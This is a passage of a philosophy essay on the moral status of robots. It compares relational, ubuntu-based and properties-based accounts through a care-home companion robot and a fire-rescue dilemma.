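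Part of Jecker and colleagues' answer relies on a mistake. They say that the man had raped and killed Miranda's friend and that Miranda feared he would do it again, but in their earlier article the friend takes her own life after the rape. Their point about loyalty doesn't depend on this. But being pro-social can't just mean being loyal, because they also say that a robot that helps its human friends commit terrible crimes would not be a person, however well it fits in with them. Adam could say that he refused to help cover up a crime. To explain why he is worse than a loyal accomplice, they need to know which relationships are good, and closeness alone doesn't make them good.

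Even if Adam behaved badly, it is odd to let this determine how much others owe him. We might call a man who informs on his wife a bad person, but we don't mean that hitting him with a hammer is less serious.

Gordon's remaining objections are about choosing between humans and robots. Jecker and colleagues had written that, other things being equal, we should always save a human over a robot, even over "Klara-Q+", an imaginary robot that relates to people better than any human could. They made exceptions for people such as Hitler and Slobodan Milošević. Gordon finds it arbitrary to save the robot over these men but not over a man who has killed fewer people. Jecker and colleagues reply that the number of victims isn't the only test. They consider Klara a person, but not those who commit genocide, nor Adam, who killed nobody.

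This answer is too broad, because if betraying a family disqualifies Adam, it should also disqualify some ordinary humans. A rescuer might then have to prefer Klara to an unfaithful husband. The original article gave a safer reason: genocide can outweigh a human's usual priority, whatever his moral status.

Gordon also argues that if a human and a robot are equally good at communing and equally kind, choosing the human is speciesism, a morally arbitrary preference for one's own species. Jecker and colleagues answer that being human connects us to other humans in ways that matter. Aliens with no relation to us might reasonably choose differently.

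The original article said that robots, like humans, should save humans first. It rejected an appeal to the "human family" because robots could use the same argument to favour each other. It relied instead on the idea that we measure personhood in human terms, by how well a being relates to humans. But this doesn't explain the priority either, because a standard based on humans need not rank humans highest, just as measuring giraffes in feet doesn't imply that humans are taller.

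### What should the manager do?

None of these philosophers discusses a case quite like Otto's, so the verdicts below are inferences from their accounts. For comparison, the table also includes Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's relational approach and Müller's derived moral status.

| Account | Does Otto matter for its own sake? | Keep Otto or hire the nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Müller | No | Nurse, unless Irene would lose more than the others gain |
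| Gunkel and Coeckelbergh | Perhaps in relation to Irene, but not to the staff | Unclear |
| Gellers | Perhaps, as part of a shared environment | Unclear |
| Showler | Not for the purpose of a common policy | Nurse |
| Metz | Almost certainly not | Nurse |
| Jecker and colleagues | Somewhat, but not as a person | Nurse, other things being equal |

Four of the six accounts favour the nurse and differ mainly in their reasons. Müller and Metz would say that only the residents' interests are at stake. For Jecker and colleagues, Otto may deserve some respect, but its claim is weaker than a human's. Other writers have used ubuntu to support human company more directly. One argument, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, is that we become more fully human through our dependence on each other, so we shouldn't consider replacing human relationships with robots until we can treat robots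 as our equals. On that argument, the nurse would be good for Irene as well as for the people who fall at night.

The different reasons would matter if Irene died next week and the company offered to leave Otto in the corridor for free. Müller and Metz would see no objection, at least for Otto's sake, to scrapping the robot instead. Jecker and colleagues might see a small objection, though it would presumably fade as people forgot Otto.

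All these accounts can give weight to what Irene would lose. If Irene stopped eating the last time Otto was away for repairs, the manager might be right to renew the contract for Irene's sake, even if the manager is certain that nobody can wrong Otto. The manager would learn more about how losing Otto would affect Irene from Irene's doctor than from any theory of robots' moral status.

### Whom should we save from a fire?

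Suppose the home catches fire before Friday. A carer can rescue only Otto or Mr Lund, a resident who moved in that afternoon and whom nobody knows yet. Kamil Mamak, a criminal law specialist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, compares what different approaches imply about such choices.

Mamak thinks that on a properties approach, the answer depends on the robot's relevant abilities. If they are like an insect's, we should save the human. If they equal a human's, preferring the human could be discrimination based on what someone is made of, and if they are greater, perhaps we should save the robot. On Kant's view of indirect duties, we should always save the human, because only humans matter in themselves. Environmental ethicists disagree. When a worker at Cincinnati Zoo killed a gorilla in 2016 to protect a three-year-old boy who had fallen into its enclosure, some weren't certain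 that the worker should have done it.

Mamak calls the relational approach the "most unclear" of all. He thinks it probably favours humans, since the relations that give robots their standing start from us. But he reports that Coeckelbergh, at a workshop in Cambridge, said the approach is anthropocentric in how we know things, but not necessarily in what matters morally. Coeckelbergh's answer leaves open whether one may sacrifice a human for a robot.

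Mr Lund's case makes the difficulty worse, because Irene loves Otto and nobody in the home has any relationship with Mr Lund. Mosakas raised a similar objection about a castaway and a Paro. On behalf of relational ethicists, Showler suggests that anyone who has to choose whether to save the castaway has entered into a relation with him. This would give Mr Lund some standing, but the carer has entered into the same relation with Otto, whom Irene also loves. The carer therefore needs another reason to prefer Mr Lund, and the obvious one is that he will burn to death in pain if she leaves him.

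Some people may find the choice hard. LMU's *Robot saved, people take the hit* describes a study led by the psychologists Sari Nijssen and Markus Paulus. Participants had to say whether they would put one individual at risk to save a group of injured people. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or a robot that was clearly a machine. According to a passage that Mamak quotes from the study, people who attributed feelings to a robot became less likely to sacrifice it. The dilemmas were imaginary, so the answers don't show what anyone would do in a real fire, but they suggest that people's reluctance to sacrifice a robot depends on a property they think it has.

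Soldiers' treatment of their robots suggests that people can honour a machine and still put humans first. Jecker and colleagues point out that American forces in Iraq readily sent robots to deal with explosives in place of soldiers, although soldiers also organised missions to rescue damaged robots and held funerals for them. The people who gave the orders may not have been the ones who mourned, so this is weak evidence about how someone attached to a robot would choose, but it is at least consistent with believing that a robot deserves a funeral and that humans should be saved first.

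Mamak adds that hesitating could be a crime. Under Polish law, a person can go to prison for up to three years for failing to help someone in immediate danger, if she could have helped without seriously endangering herself or another person. The law counts only humans as persons, so a witness who refuses to sacrifice a robot to save someone could be guilty, just like one who refuses to use her expensive coat to put out the flames on a burning man. A witness who honestly mistook the robot for a human would commit no crime. Mamak therefore recommends making humanoid robots easy to recognise from a distance, for example with a light on the head, and having them signal to self-driving cars that they are not people.

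This is good practical advice, and it would help even people who disagree about moral status. It doesn't settle the moral question, and Mamak presents it as advice for those who want to keep the law's present priorities. Laws also differ. English law, for instance, imposes no general duty to rescue strangers, though a carer has duties to her residents.

### Is a mixed account still relational?

We can test this by changing one fact about Otto at a time. Suppose first that everyone in the home comes to love Otto, but Otto stays the same. On Metz's account, its moral status doesn't change, because it still can't benefit from anyone's solidarity. On the account that Jecker and colleagues defend, Otto comes closer to being a person if it also behaves kindly. On Showler's account, the change matters only if it leads people to value different properties.

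Suppose instead that the staff remain indifferent, and the engineers discover that being erased would terrify Otto. Metz can say that Otto has had some moral status all along, and that the engineers were wrong about it. Showler can say this only to people who already care about terror. Jecker and colleagues hold that sentience may enhance personhood but isn't essential to it, so they would have to object to the erasure mainly because Otto is Irene's companion. They would have much less reason to object to erasing a second Otto that nobody had met.

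Metz handles the discovery best, but he does so by making standing depend on what Otto is like. A capacity for communal relations is like the solubility of sugar. Dissolving happens between sugar and water, but sugar is soluble even in a dry jar because of how it is made. Metz has therefore conceded the objection that properties return through the relation, at least about who has moral status. His view still differs from Singer's, because relations explain why the capacity matters and affect the ranking. Singer gives equal weight to equal suffering, whereas Metz would give a human more standing than a rat even if a trap hurt both equally.

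Jecker and colleagues concede less, because they hold that actually having a place in a community can raise a robot's standing. But they therefore have to explain which communities are good enough to confer that standing, why humans come first even when a robot is a better companion, and what protects a being that no one has accepted into a community.

A simpler combination would let a being's own features decide whether anyone can wrong it, and let relations decide who owes it what. Most defenders of the properties approach could accept this without changing their minds about moral status, so it does little to vindicate the relational approach. But it would help the manager. The home put Otto in Irene's room and let her come to rely on it, so the manager owes her more than a visiting inspector does. If the manager hires the nurse, she could tell him the names of Irene's brothers and ask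 him to start his shift by sitting with Irene for an hour.
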